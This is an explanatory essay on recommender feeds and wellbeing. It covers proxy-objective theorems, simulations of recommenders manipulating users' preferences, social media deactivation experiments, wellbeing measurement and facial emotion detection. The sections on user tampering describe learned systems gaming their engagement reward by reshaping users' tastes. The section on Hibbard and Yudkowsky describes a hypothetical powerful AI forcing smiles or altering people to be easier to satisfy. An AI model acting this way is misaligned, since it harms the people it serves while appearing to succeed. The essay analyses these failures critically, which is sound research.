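| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the feed starts with very little revenue or good engagement and can gain a lot of both for a small loss of diversity. Utility is highest in the second row, but the proxy keeps rising after that. The last step is the worst trade-off, since the proxy gains about 0.1 while utility loses almost 2. The designer would have seen both the proxy and people's lives improve for some time before this, so early success is poor evidence that further optimisation will help.

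The loss in this example is modest, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually bring utility down to or below any given level, however terrible. The theorem also shows that, without compactness, one can construct an incomplete objective and a way of maximising it that don't have this result.

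A simpler invented case shows why the loss keeps growing. Suppose each trade adds one unit of engagement and uses up one unit of community wellbeing. The first unit of engagement is worth 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, but every unit of wellbeing is worth 1. After ten trades, people have gained slightly less than 2 and lost 10. The total gain never reaches 2, while the loss grows by 1 with each trade. The system continues because its objective still rises a little each time. If wellbeing had a minimum, the loss would stop there, which is why the theorem needs the second condition. The four-attribute example can't show a limitless loss because the cap on the sum of squares keeps every attribute between −10 and 10, although the paper presents the example as an instance of this theorem.

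The theorem's conditions only partly fit a social media feed. Space at the top of a feed is limited, and the appeal of more engagement probably diminishes. But the theorem assumes that the system can make any trade the resource allows, whereas a ranking system can only reorder the posts that exist, although creators who adapt to the ranking will gradually supply more extreme ones. The attributes also don't always compete. Facebook's clickbait and YouTube's tabloid-style videos seem to have been bad for users and, in the long run, for activity too, so removing them could improve both. In the model's terms, those feeds were wasting some of the resource, and improving one attribute requires sacrificing another only once that waste is gone.

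The theorem also requires a single fixed objective and optimisation that never stops. Platforms change their weights often and include some quality terms besides predicted engagement. Users can also leave, which limits how miserable a feed can make them, though leaving protects people less when the damage is to something they share, such as their democracy. "Without limit" is therefore unrealistic for any actual feed. However, much weaker assumptions are enough for the argument that the system will sacrifice whatever its objective omits if doing so raises the score.

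The model assumes that the objective perfectly measures the attributes it includes, which is too favourable to platforms. A platform that wants good engagement and counts replies leaves out diversity and wellbeing, and it also mismeasures good engagement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything the objective leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the platform would have to hold steady things it can't measure. The other is to keep revising the objective so that it counts whatever matters most at the moment. A designer who looked again at the second row of the table would see that more revenue no longer made up for the lost wellbeing, and would stop. Revising the objective works only if the system moves slowly compared with the revisions and doesn't waste resources. If the system might sacrifice a great deal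 of wellbeing for almost no revenue, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if the assumptions of both hold.

### When the feed changes the user

The discussion so far has assumed that the feed doesn't change users' preferences. If it can, a system can also raise engagement by making users easier to engage. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why this may work. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and someone with a strong taste may click more than someone with mild ones. People whose choices are predictable are also easier to serve. Ordinary engagement metrics don't penalise changes in preferences, so a system that completely replaced someone's preferences would appear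 to be doing well if the person kept clicking.

Whether a system can learn to do this as a strategy depends largely on how far ahead its reward extends. A myopic system chooses whatever is most likely to get the next click. A system trained with reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, so it can favour a recommendation that does badly now but makes later ones more successful.

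Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, but each right-wing article makes the user angrier and raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing article by 4 percentage points (the 4 is invented). Showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately but adds 0.04 for each left-wing article shown later, so total clicks rise if at least eight follow. A system that maximises clicks over the next thirty recommendations would therefore show the right-wing article, while one that counts only the immediate click would never show it for this reason.

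Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a very similar situation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They use "user tampering" to mean that a recommender manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions to raise long-term engagement. They define it more exactly with a causal diagram. In the diagram, a recommendation can lead to reward because the user likes the item, as the designer intended. It can also change the user's hidden interests, which then affect how the user responds to later recommendations.

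Tampering is called "learnable" if the system can affect the user's interests and would score higher by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. The distinction matters because an opportunity to manipulate people isn't evidence that a particular system has learned to do so.

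In the simulation, a standard reinforcement learning method called Q-learning made 30 recommendations to each of five invented users, who ranged from strong left to strong right. For each recommendation, it chose between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the rule that articles from the opposing side make partisans more inclined to click on articles from their own side, which they based loosely on research into polarization.

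The system learned to work in three stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, despite the low chance of a click, and spent the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist alone, since nothing it could show that user would have helped. The pattern also appeared with simulated users that weren't used in training.

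But tampering gained the system very little. A crude alternative earned a similar reward by recommending at random for the first third of the time and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying because the gain was so small, since repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy although a harmless one was nearly as good. The small gain also suggests that a platform could give up tampering and lose little, at least in a world like the simulated one.

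Carroll and colleagues found a larger gain in their simulation. Following an idea from economics, their simulated users drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Certain preferences also made users' choices more predictable. They compared a myopic recommender with one trained for long-run engagement, then estimated how much the same users would have valued the chosen items if their preferences had never changed, or had developed under a feed that picked items at random.

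| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement by moving users towards one narrow range of tastes. Judged by the users' original preferences, its recommendations had about zero value. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can change users' preferences even when it has no incentive to plan the change. With the penalty added, the long-run system did far better when judged by the users' other possible preferences, and it got only slightly less engagement than the myopic system.

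Both standards of comparison are imperfect. Judging every change by a person's starting preferences would count learning to like jazz as damage. Carroll and colleagues use the random feed as a rough stand-in for how people would develop without a recommender, but people's tastes don't normally develop by looking at random posts. They describe both standards as ways of flagging changes that deserve a closer look. Simulations can't determine which version of a person's preferences ought to count.

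A platform can't easily stop a recommender from tampering with users by applying the methods researchers have proposed for systems that interfere with their own reward, because the recommender changes its users and leaves its reward function alone. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding a system for the engagement predicted by a saved model of the user's earlier preferences. That would remove the incentive to tamper, but a user who became interested in politics on their own would keep receiving a feed based on their old preferences.

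### What is known about real feeds

Both simulations were designed so that manipulation could increase the recommender's reward. Carroll and colleagues say so, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that their experiment shows tampering is possible but reveals less about how it would appear on a real platform. The simulations are good evidence that an ordinary learning method can find a manipulative strategy when one exists, but they don't show how often one exists on YouTube or Instagram.

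Showing that a deployed feed exploits tampering would require evidence that its recommendations change what users want, that this change raises later engagement, and that the system chooses those recommendations partly because of that effect. Carroll and colleagues offer some support for the first condition, citing experiments in which changes to displayed content affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. The third is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing the system with one trained where users can't be influenced. Researchers can simulate those conditions, but outsiders have no way to make the comparison for a real platform.

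Users' behaviour can also change what a recommender shows them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a live platform in which a temporary campaign to promote social good changed what users did, and the recommender then learned from the new behaviour. The categories of content in users' feeds shifted, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper attributes the lasting effect mainly to the recommender's adaptation rather than to persuasion or novelty. This is direct evidence that a ranking system can prolong a brief change in behaviour. It isn't evidence of tampering, since the campaign caused the original change and the recommender adapted to it.

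A feedback loop can also make a proxy a worse measure of its target without changing anyone's tastes. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists on a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs that did well early by chance moved up the list and attracted more attention. A few came to dominate, and popularity varied widely between identical runs. The songs' quality, as measured in a control group, predicted their popularity poorly. A similar loop on a real feed could narrow what users see and make it look as if their interests had narrowed, even if they hadn't.

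The audience may change as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss earlier work in which Krueger and others point out that a recommender can end up with more predictable users either by changing its existing users or by attracting a larger share of people who are easy to serve. If an app's users become more extreme over several years, some may have changed their minds and some moderates may have left, and overall engagement figures can't distinguish between the two.

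Today's feeds may not plan very far ahead. X's weighted sum of predicted actions is closer to the myopic system than to the long-run one, and Stray and colleagues note that current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes. However, Carroll and colleagues describe optimising for long-run engagement as a growing trend, and cite reinforcement learning work from YouTube and Meta that produced significant gains in real use.

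The incentive to change users could also arise without reinforcement learning. Platforms tune their weights through experiments, and the longer an experiment runs, the more time a set of weights has to change the people who see the feed. Long experiments expose clickbait, but they would also favour weights that made users easier to satisfy, and platforms couldn't distinguish that from a real improvement using retention figures.

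## What happiness and wellbeing are, and how they are measured

A platform can also ask its users how they are, but that question covers several things. On the same evening, a person can feel cheerful, regret the last hour on their phone, think their life is going badly and find their work worthwhile.

Affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. Session satisfaction is a person's judgement of one visit to a platform, and Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms ask users about it when they next open the app. A life evaluation is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. A sense of purpose is the feeling that what one does is worthwhile, and someone nursing a dying parent may feel it strongly even during the worst month of their life.

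Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, compared 155 countries using the Gallup World Poll. When they held social support, freedom and a few other conditions constant, people in richer countries evaluated their lives more highly but reported no more laughter or enjoyment. Their explanation is that emotions depend mostly on the events of the day, while life evaluations reflect a person's circumstances more broadly. Using a feed is one of those daily events, so it would probably affect people's mood first, and their life evaluations only if the effect lasted or built up.

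### Pleasure, desires and objective goods

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into three groups, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

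A hedonist would choose the feed that leaves users feeling best over the long run. On this view, mindless scrolling is good for users if they enjoy it and it doesn't displace something better.

A desire theorist's choice of feed depends on which desires count. If they are the desires people have at the moment, engagement may be a reasonable guide. Many desire theorists instead count what people would want if they were well informed and had thought about it, which favours a feed based on considered answers. Desires can also concern the world outside the app. Somebody who wants to understand a war gets what they want only if the posts they read are true, however well informed they feel.

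An objective list theorist would promote posts that teach people something or keep friends in touch, even if users enjoyed other posts more. The difficulty is deciding who writes the list. Stray and colleagues link wellbeing to values such as connection, belonging, recognition and compassion. They refined their list with about 40 people from member organisations of Partnership on AI, and they don't claim that it is universal.

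Suppose a woman reads an investigation into neglect at the company that runs her father's care home. She is upset for the rest of the evening, but she is glad she read it. A desire theorist can say that reading it was good for her because she wants to know how the home treats her father, and anyone who lists knowledge as a good would agree. A hedonist can agree only if reading it prevents worse suffering later, for instance because she moves him to another home. If she can do nothing, the hedonist has to count reading it as a loss.

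*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which exposure to political news reduced psychological wellbeing. A feed that ranked posts only by their effect on mood would therefore tend to rank political news low, including reports that readers would have chosen to see.

Hedonists have more trouble with a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they want to actually have friends and do things, not just feel as if they did. Hedonists can reply that people may just be afraid to give up the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to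 imagine they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay.

Suppose two social media users are equally cheerful because hundreds of accounts praise their posts, but one user's admirers are all bots. As long as she doesn't know, she will answer every question about her mood or her life just as the other user does. A hedonist must conclude that both lives are going equally well. A desire theorist can say that the deceived user's life is going worse, because she wants real admirers and has none.

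A user who has learned to want little is a harder case for desire theorists. Suppose a lonely man has given up hoping for company and wants nothing from an evening except a few hours of videos, which his feed supplies. He has what he wants, and may truthfully say that he's content. The economist Amartya Sen raised this problem about people in lasting poverty, who may reduce their hopes to what seems possible. A desire theorist can reply that the man would want more if he knew what was open to him, but then somebody has to work out what he would want. An objective list theorist can say that he is worse off because he lacks friends, but the same would then apply to a hermit who prefers to be alone. A feed might even cause the problem. Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender gained engagement by narrowing its users' tastes, and people changed in that way might report being satisfied.

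Each account has trouble with at least one of these cases. A platform doesn't have to commit to any one account, but it does have to choose which questions to ask its users. Questions about affect come closest to measuring what hedonists mean by wellbeing, and life evaluations let people apply their own standard, but neither can show whether someone's friends are real.

### What the questionnaires ask

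Governments used to rely on employment, crime and prosperity as proxies for wellbeing. According to Stray and colleagues, they now increasingly ask people about their wellbeing too, although there is still little consensus on how to define it.

| Instrument | What people answer | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | Where their life stands between the worst possible for them (0) and the best possible (10) | The top rung depends on what people can imagine for themselves |
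| Satisfaction With Life Scale | How far they agree with five statements, such as "The conditions of my life are excellent" | It gives little information about daily mood |
| Gallup's affect questions | Whether they felt enjoyment, worry, anger and so on during a lot of yesterday | A yes or no hides how strong the feeling was |
| PANAS (Positive and Negative Affect Schedule) | How strongly they have felt each of 20 emotions, such as "enthusiastic" or "nervous" | The list leaves out "happy", "sad" and "calm" |
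| Experience sampling | How they feel now, whenever their phone prompts them | People tire of the prompts and may ignore them at the worst moments |

The man who has learned to want little might put himself on rung 8 of the ladder because he can't picture anything much better. The image of a ladder may also influence the answer. Nilsson and colleagues reported in 2024 that it makes people think about power and wealth, so the question might miss some of the benefit when a feed improves people's friendships.

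A more general dispute concerns averaging these numbers. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that nobody knows whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, and that stretching part of the scale can reverse which of two groups is happier on average. Kaiser and Oswald defended the numbers in 2022 by showing that people's ratings of their feelings predict whether they later leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood. Both points can be right, because the answers evidently contain information, but a tiny difference between two averages may depend on the distances assumed between points on the scale.

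Questions about the past week or month also rely on memory. People tend to judge an episode by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Someone who enjoys forty minutes of a session and then quarrels in the last five may remember the whole session as unpleasant. Experience sampling largely avoids this by asking people how they feel at the time, but the woman reading about the care home would report only that she was upset.

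People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next. Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked the same people about their life satisfaction and feelings twice, two weeks apart, and found correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 between the two sets of answers. Some of that variation is real change, but the rest is noise, which makes small effects harder to detect. Platforms could instead infer emotion from words, faces or behaviour, or ask about single posts, but the studies of wellbeing below all rely on asking people about themselves.

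### Switching off Facebook and Instagram

Hundreds of studies compare the moods of heavy and light users of social media. They can't easily show whether the app made anyone unhappy, because unhappy people may also use it more. Experiments can test this more easily by paying randomly chosen people to stop using the app. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid one such group to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. The group's subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They spent more time with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. But they knew less about the news, which counts against the gain in subjective wellbeing if knowledge is part of a good life.

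Allcott and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in 2025, conducted before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay away for the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about leaving social media, which reduced the risk that one group would try harder to give the expected answers. The comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

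After the election, the researchers asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The five answers ran from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). Positive numbers in the table mean that people who left were better off.

| Effect in standard deviations | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.024 |
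| All three combined | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The combined Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after adjusting for the 61 outcomes the team tested. The adjustment raises its p-value from 0.016 to 0.14, above the limit of 0.05 that the team had set in advance.

Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 sd on average, over four times as much. But the control group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 sd worse around the election than before or after it, and the effect of leaving Facebook was large enough to offset most of that drop. The effect might be smaller in a politically quieter year, although politically active users didn't benefit significantly more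 than others.

People who left Facebook or Instagram mostly switched to other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram replaced all of that time with other apps. The experiment therefore mainly compares using Facebook and Instagram with using other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. It can't isolate the effect of ranking, because leaving also takes away friends' messages in the feed, photos and groups. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble ordinary users, but people willing to leave for $25 a week may differ in ways that weighting can't correct.

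### Platforms for friends and platforms for content

The World Happiness Report (2026) compares more platforms, but only by correlation. Helliwell and colleagues used a 2021 national survey from Mexico that asked how often people used each of five platforms. They controlled for social and economic differences and found that people who used WhatsApp and Facebook more had higher life satisfaction and more positive emotions. Use of X, Instagram and TikTok was generally associated with lower happiness and with significantly more negative emotions and mental health problems. The researchers call WhatsApp and Facebook "social connection" platforms and the other three "algorithmic content" platforms.

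In 11 of 17 Latin American countries, social connection platforms had a more favourable association with life satisfaction than algorithmic platforms did. The difference was statistically significant in five countries, and no country had a significant difference in the other direction. Across all the outcomes in both surveys, the gap between the two types of platform was between 0.06 and 0.10 in standardised units. The algorithmic platforms' own association with life satisfaction was significantly positive in six of the 17 countries and significantly negative in only one, so they weren't generally associated with unhappiness.

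Ranking algorithms alone may not explain the gap, because Facebook also ranks its feed by predicted engagement. The two types of platform differ in many other ways, including who uses them, how visual they are and how many posts come from strangers. More frequent Facebook users in Mexico were happier, while Americans who left Facebook became slightly happier. These results seem to conflict, but both could be true because the countries and questions differ. However, when Allcott and colleagues estimated the effects in their own data without using the random assignment, the results were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. That is a good reason not to treat a survey gap of 0.06 to 0.10 as an effect of the platform.

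The report's evidence on teenagers has the same limitation. In a survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower out of 10 than girls who used it for less than an hour. The difference was close to zero for boys outside Western Europe. Helliwell and colleagues point out that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media, which would make its effect look larger than it is.

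### Why ranking experiments seldom find an effect

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions" and surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the recent changes with people who had gone without them for six months. It found no difference in general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal document for this and don't report the wording of the question or the size of each group. In a test the same year, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. People may therefore like a product slightly more without their lives improving.

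Other tests had similar results. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing didn't change. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a later test of alternative feeds, also found no effect on wellbeing. Large ranking changes have typically moved broad measures like wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks.

Effects of that size are hard to detect, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose an experiment has n people in each of two groups. If one measures wellbeing in standard deviations, chance alone produces differences between the groups with a standard error (their typical size) of √(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, which statisticians call 80% power, the true effect d must be larger by another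 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in all:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and therefore n = 15.7/d²

| True effect | For comparison | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 sd | The average psychological intervention | 215 |
| 0.06 sd | Five extra weeks without Facebook | 4,400 |
| 0.05 sd | More than most ranking changes achieve | 6,300 |
| 0.02 sd | A third of the effect of leaving Facebook | 39,200 |

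Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Small experiments can also overstate effects. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week, and the largest effect, 0.47 sd, came from a trial with 140 people. With 70 people in each group, a simple comparison has 80% power only for effects of about 0.47 sd or more. If the true effect is much smaller, a trial of this size will usually find no significant effect, and any it does find will be inflated by chance. This probably helps explain why the earlier trials averaged 0.11 sd, nearly twice the new figure for Facebook.

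The table gives the number of people who must answer the survey. If 5% of users respond (an invented figure), a platform looking for an effect of 0.02 sd must send the survey to about 785,000 users in each group to get the 39,200 responses it needs. If it surveys the same people before and after the change, and their two answers have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first answer reduces the responses needed to about 25,100 per group.

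Poorly timed questions can hide much of an effect. Allcott and colleagues' questions covered the past four weeks. If a platform used them at the end of a two-week test, half the period they covered would be from before the change. A real effect of 0.04 sd might then look like 0.02 sd, and the platform would need four times as many people to detect it. The 2018 survey avoided these problems better than most. If its two groups were equal in size, it had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.018 sd.

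### Little effect, or effects the tests miss

These results could mean that feeds matter little to how people's lives go. That fits the deactivation experiments, where removing the whole app changed mood only slightly and heavy users didn't benefit significantly more than light ones. Other parts of life also seem to matter much more. Among girls in the 47-country survey, life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.34 with feeling that they belonged at school and −0.08 with hours on social media.

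The 2018 survey is strong evidence that one ranking change had no large average effect over six months. But Facebook ranked by predicted engagement both before and after the change, so the survey can't show what a feed with a different aim would do. A better ranking could also have a larger effect than leaving Facebook does. People who leave lose contact with friends as well as whatever was making them anxious, and a better ranking might remove only the source of anxiety.

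The other reading is that feeds do affect wellbeing but the tests miss the effects, perhaps because they are small. In the Facebook experiment, an increase in happiness of 0.064 sd was 0.053 of a step on the five-point scale. An increase of 0.02 sd would therefore be like 1.7% of people moving from happy "sometimes" to happy "often". For an app with 100 million users, that is 1.7 million people. A platform could reasonably care about an effect of this size and still have no practical way to detect it in an ordinary test.

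The effects might also be large for a few people. If 5% of users lose 0.4 sd and nobody else is affected, the average loss is 0.02 sd. A platform that knew who those users were could detect the harm by surveying 98 of them in each group, but one that sampled from all users would need 39,200 in each group. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. Several platforms at their workshop said they frequently see large differences between groups, while others thought such cases were fairly rare.

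The deactivation experiment offers some support. Leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 sd (p = 0.002), and the estimates for all other groups were less than half as large. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences among the four age and gender groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook benefited people over 35 more. Averages can also hide opposite effects. According to the World Happiness Report, the heaviest teenage users, especially boys, were more likely than light users to rate their lives a perfect 10 and also more likely to rate them 4 or below.

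Finally, a feed might change life for a whole community, as in the product market traps also discussed in Sunstein's *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026). An experiment that takes a few scattered users off a platform can't test this, because their friends are still on it. Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005 is a better test. Braghieri and others found that students' mental health fell by 0.085 standard deviations when the site reached their college, about 40% more than the later experiment would suggest. But Facebook had no news feed at first, so this is evidence about social networks rather than ranking.

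A European study in the World Happiness Report found that using the internet seems beneficial when few of a person's peers use social media and more harmful as more of them do. The study used differences in local internet speed to separate cause from effect, which works only if areas with faster connections don't also have other advantages.

To test a feed's effect on a community, a platform would have to change it for entire schools or towns. People at the same school tend to resemble one another, so each additional student provides less new information. Suppose each school has 500 users and 2% of the variation in wellbeing is between schools (both figures are invented). Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would then take about 11 times as many people as a test that assigns individuals at random, or roughly 138 schools in each group.

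## Reading happiness from faces, words and behaviour

Detecting a small change in users' happiness can take tens of thousands of survey answers, and most people ignore surveys. A platform wouldn't need surveys if it could tell how people feel from the words they post, the way they use their phones or, with a camera, their faces. It could also use these signals to get a happiness figure for each post, which a questionnaire about the past month can't provide.

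### Rewarding a machine for smiles

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed something similar for machines far more intelligent than people. He wanted them to care about human happiness, but he distrusted written rules because a clever machine could look for loopholes in them. Under his plan, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability into more capable machines as their source of reward, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had produced it.

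Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average. He also suggested rewarding the machine for people's predicted health and wealth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked in a draft book chapter whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in an email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector more accurate than a human being, and that molecules would not fool it. He added that he had already improved the proposal in 2004, so that the machine would keep revising how it recognises happiness according to whether people agreed with its judgements.

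Yudkowsky's fuller answer raises two separate problems. The first is that the detector may have learned the wrong concept. Yudkowsky explains in *Magical Categories* that a set of photos labelled "smile" or "not a smile" fits an enormous number of concepts. Suppose an image has only nine pixels, each black or white. There are 512 possible images and 2⁵¹² ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. After 100 of the images have been correctly labelled, 2⁴¹² of those divisions still fit every label. The machine adopts one of them depending on how it generalises, and the training photos didn't include molecular smiley faces. People don't identify smiles by looks alone either. Most would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

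The other problem remains even if the detector classifies every human face as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can force their faces into permanent smiles, and the detector will correctly classify everyone as smiling. Hibbard's point about accuracy is a reasonable reply to the worry about molecules, but a more accurate detector would not prevent forced smiles. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 version would fail in the same way, with the machine mass-producing whatever it counted as people agreeing that they were happy.

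In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake, because even a machine that correctly recognised long-term life satisfaction could earn more reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy. He then considered the argument about smiley faces moot. Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender did something similar when it narrowed its users' tastes.

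A social media feed that infers happiness from faces could misclassify an expression. It could also detect a smile correctly but count it as happiness when the person is only being polite.

### From a movement to a feeling

A platform that treats a smile as a sign of wellbeing assumes that its software detected the facial movement correctly and that the movement expressed an emotion, rather than being a greeting or a habit. It also assumes that the person felt that emotion and that the feeling indicates their life is going well.

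Software detects smiles fairly well. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial program with an experienced human rater. Their agreement was 0.94 for joyful faces, where 1 is perfect, but only around 0.7 for other expressions. The researchers also had to drop seven people with implausibly high scores, after finding that makeup or eyebrow shape could register as sadness, and naturally large eyes as fear. *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) tested a different program against a trained coder. Only 10 of the 25 facial movements the program tracks, including the smile, met the study's standard for agreement, although some of the disagreements may have been the single coder's mistakes.

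The evidence for inferring feelings from faces is much weaker. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including happiness. Their criteria included reliability (how consistently people make the expected face when they feel an emotion), specificity (how rarely they make that face when they don't feel it), and whether the results hold across situations and cultures.

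Reliability was better than chance but poor. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, the average correlation between an emotion and its expected face was 0.32, and people made the expected face in only 19% of emotional episodes. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) cites a later meta-analysis of 76 studies, which found a correlation of 0.31 and a proportion of 22%. All four figures are averages over the six emotions.

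Most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the emotion, so specificity is harder to judge. The best-known candidate for a sincere smile is the Duchenne smile, which also raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Among judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 produced one in one study and 25 of 119 in another. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did. People can also produce it on purpose, and *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* (2019) found the same wrinkles in posed smiles.

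Anger doesn't necessarily stop people from smiling. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025), people on video calls reported more joy in the part of the experiment meant to make them joyful than in the part meant to make them angry, but software detected no significant difference in how much joy their faces showed.

In 2019 Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional events. Researchers had mostly asked people in these societies to label or pose expressions. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) describes a famous experiment in which Americans recognised faces posed by people in Papua New Guinea "with high accuracy". Barrett and colleagues give more mixed figures for a test of this kind. American students matched the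 smile with happiness 73% of the time but recognised the fear pose only 18% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among six words. People seem to recognise smiles across cultures more easily than most other expressions, at least when the smiles are posed.

Posed faces are a poor test of software because, as *Faking It Isn’t Making It* (2025) points out, a posed face has no felt emotion behind it to compare it with. The photographs in many standard sets are also chosen because observers agree on how to label them. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026) criticises this because agreement doesn't show that angry people actually look like the photographs labelled "anger". A pilot study of one commercial product, *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* (2026), acknowledges that its use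 of posed expressions may have overstated how well the software performs.

### The case for faces

Many psychologists think that Barrett and colleagues overstate the importance of this variation. On the "basic emotion" view associated with Paul Ekman, each emotion has a typical expression, and people depart from it because they follow social rules about what to show, or suppress what they feel. Even if this is true, it may not help a platform much, because a camera can't distinguish a suppressed smile from no smile at all.

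Faces may be informative on average even if they are unreliable for one person. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed thousands of reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average expressions a video produced predicted, with "remarkable accuracy", the average experience people reported. Facial movements largely had the same meaning in each place, though many expressions were subtler in Japan. Individuals varied greatly, partly because they felt different things about the same video. A platform could therefore learn from a thousand viewers' faces how people react to a video on average, without knowing how the next viewer felt.

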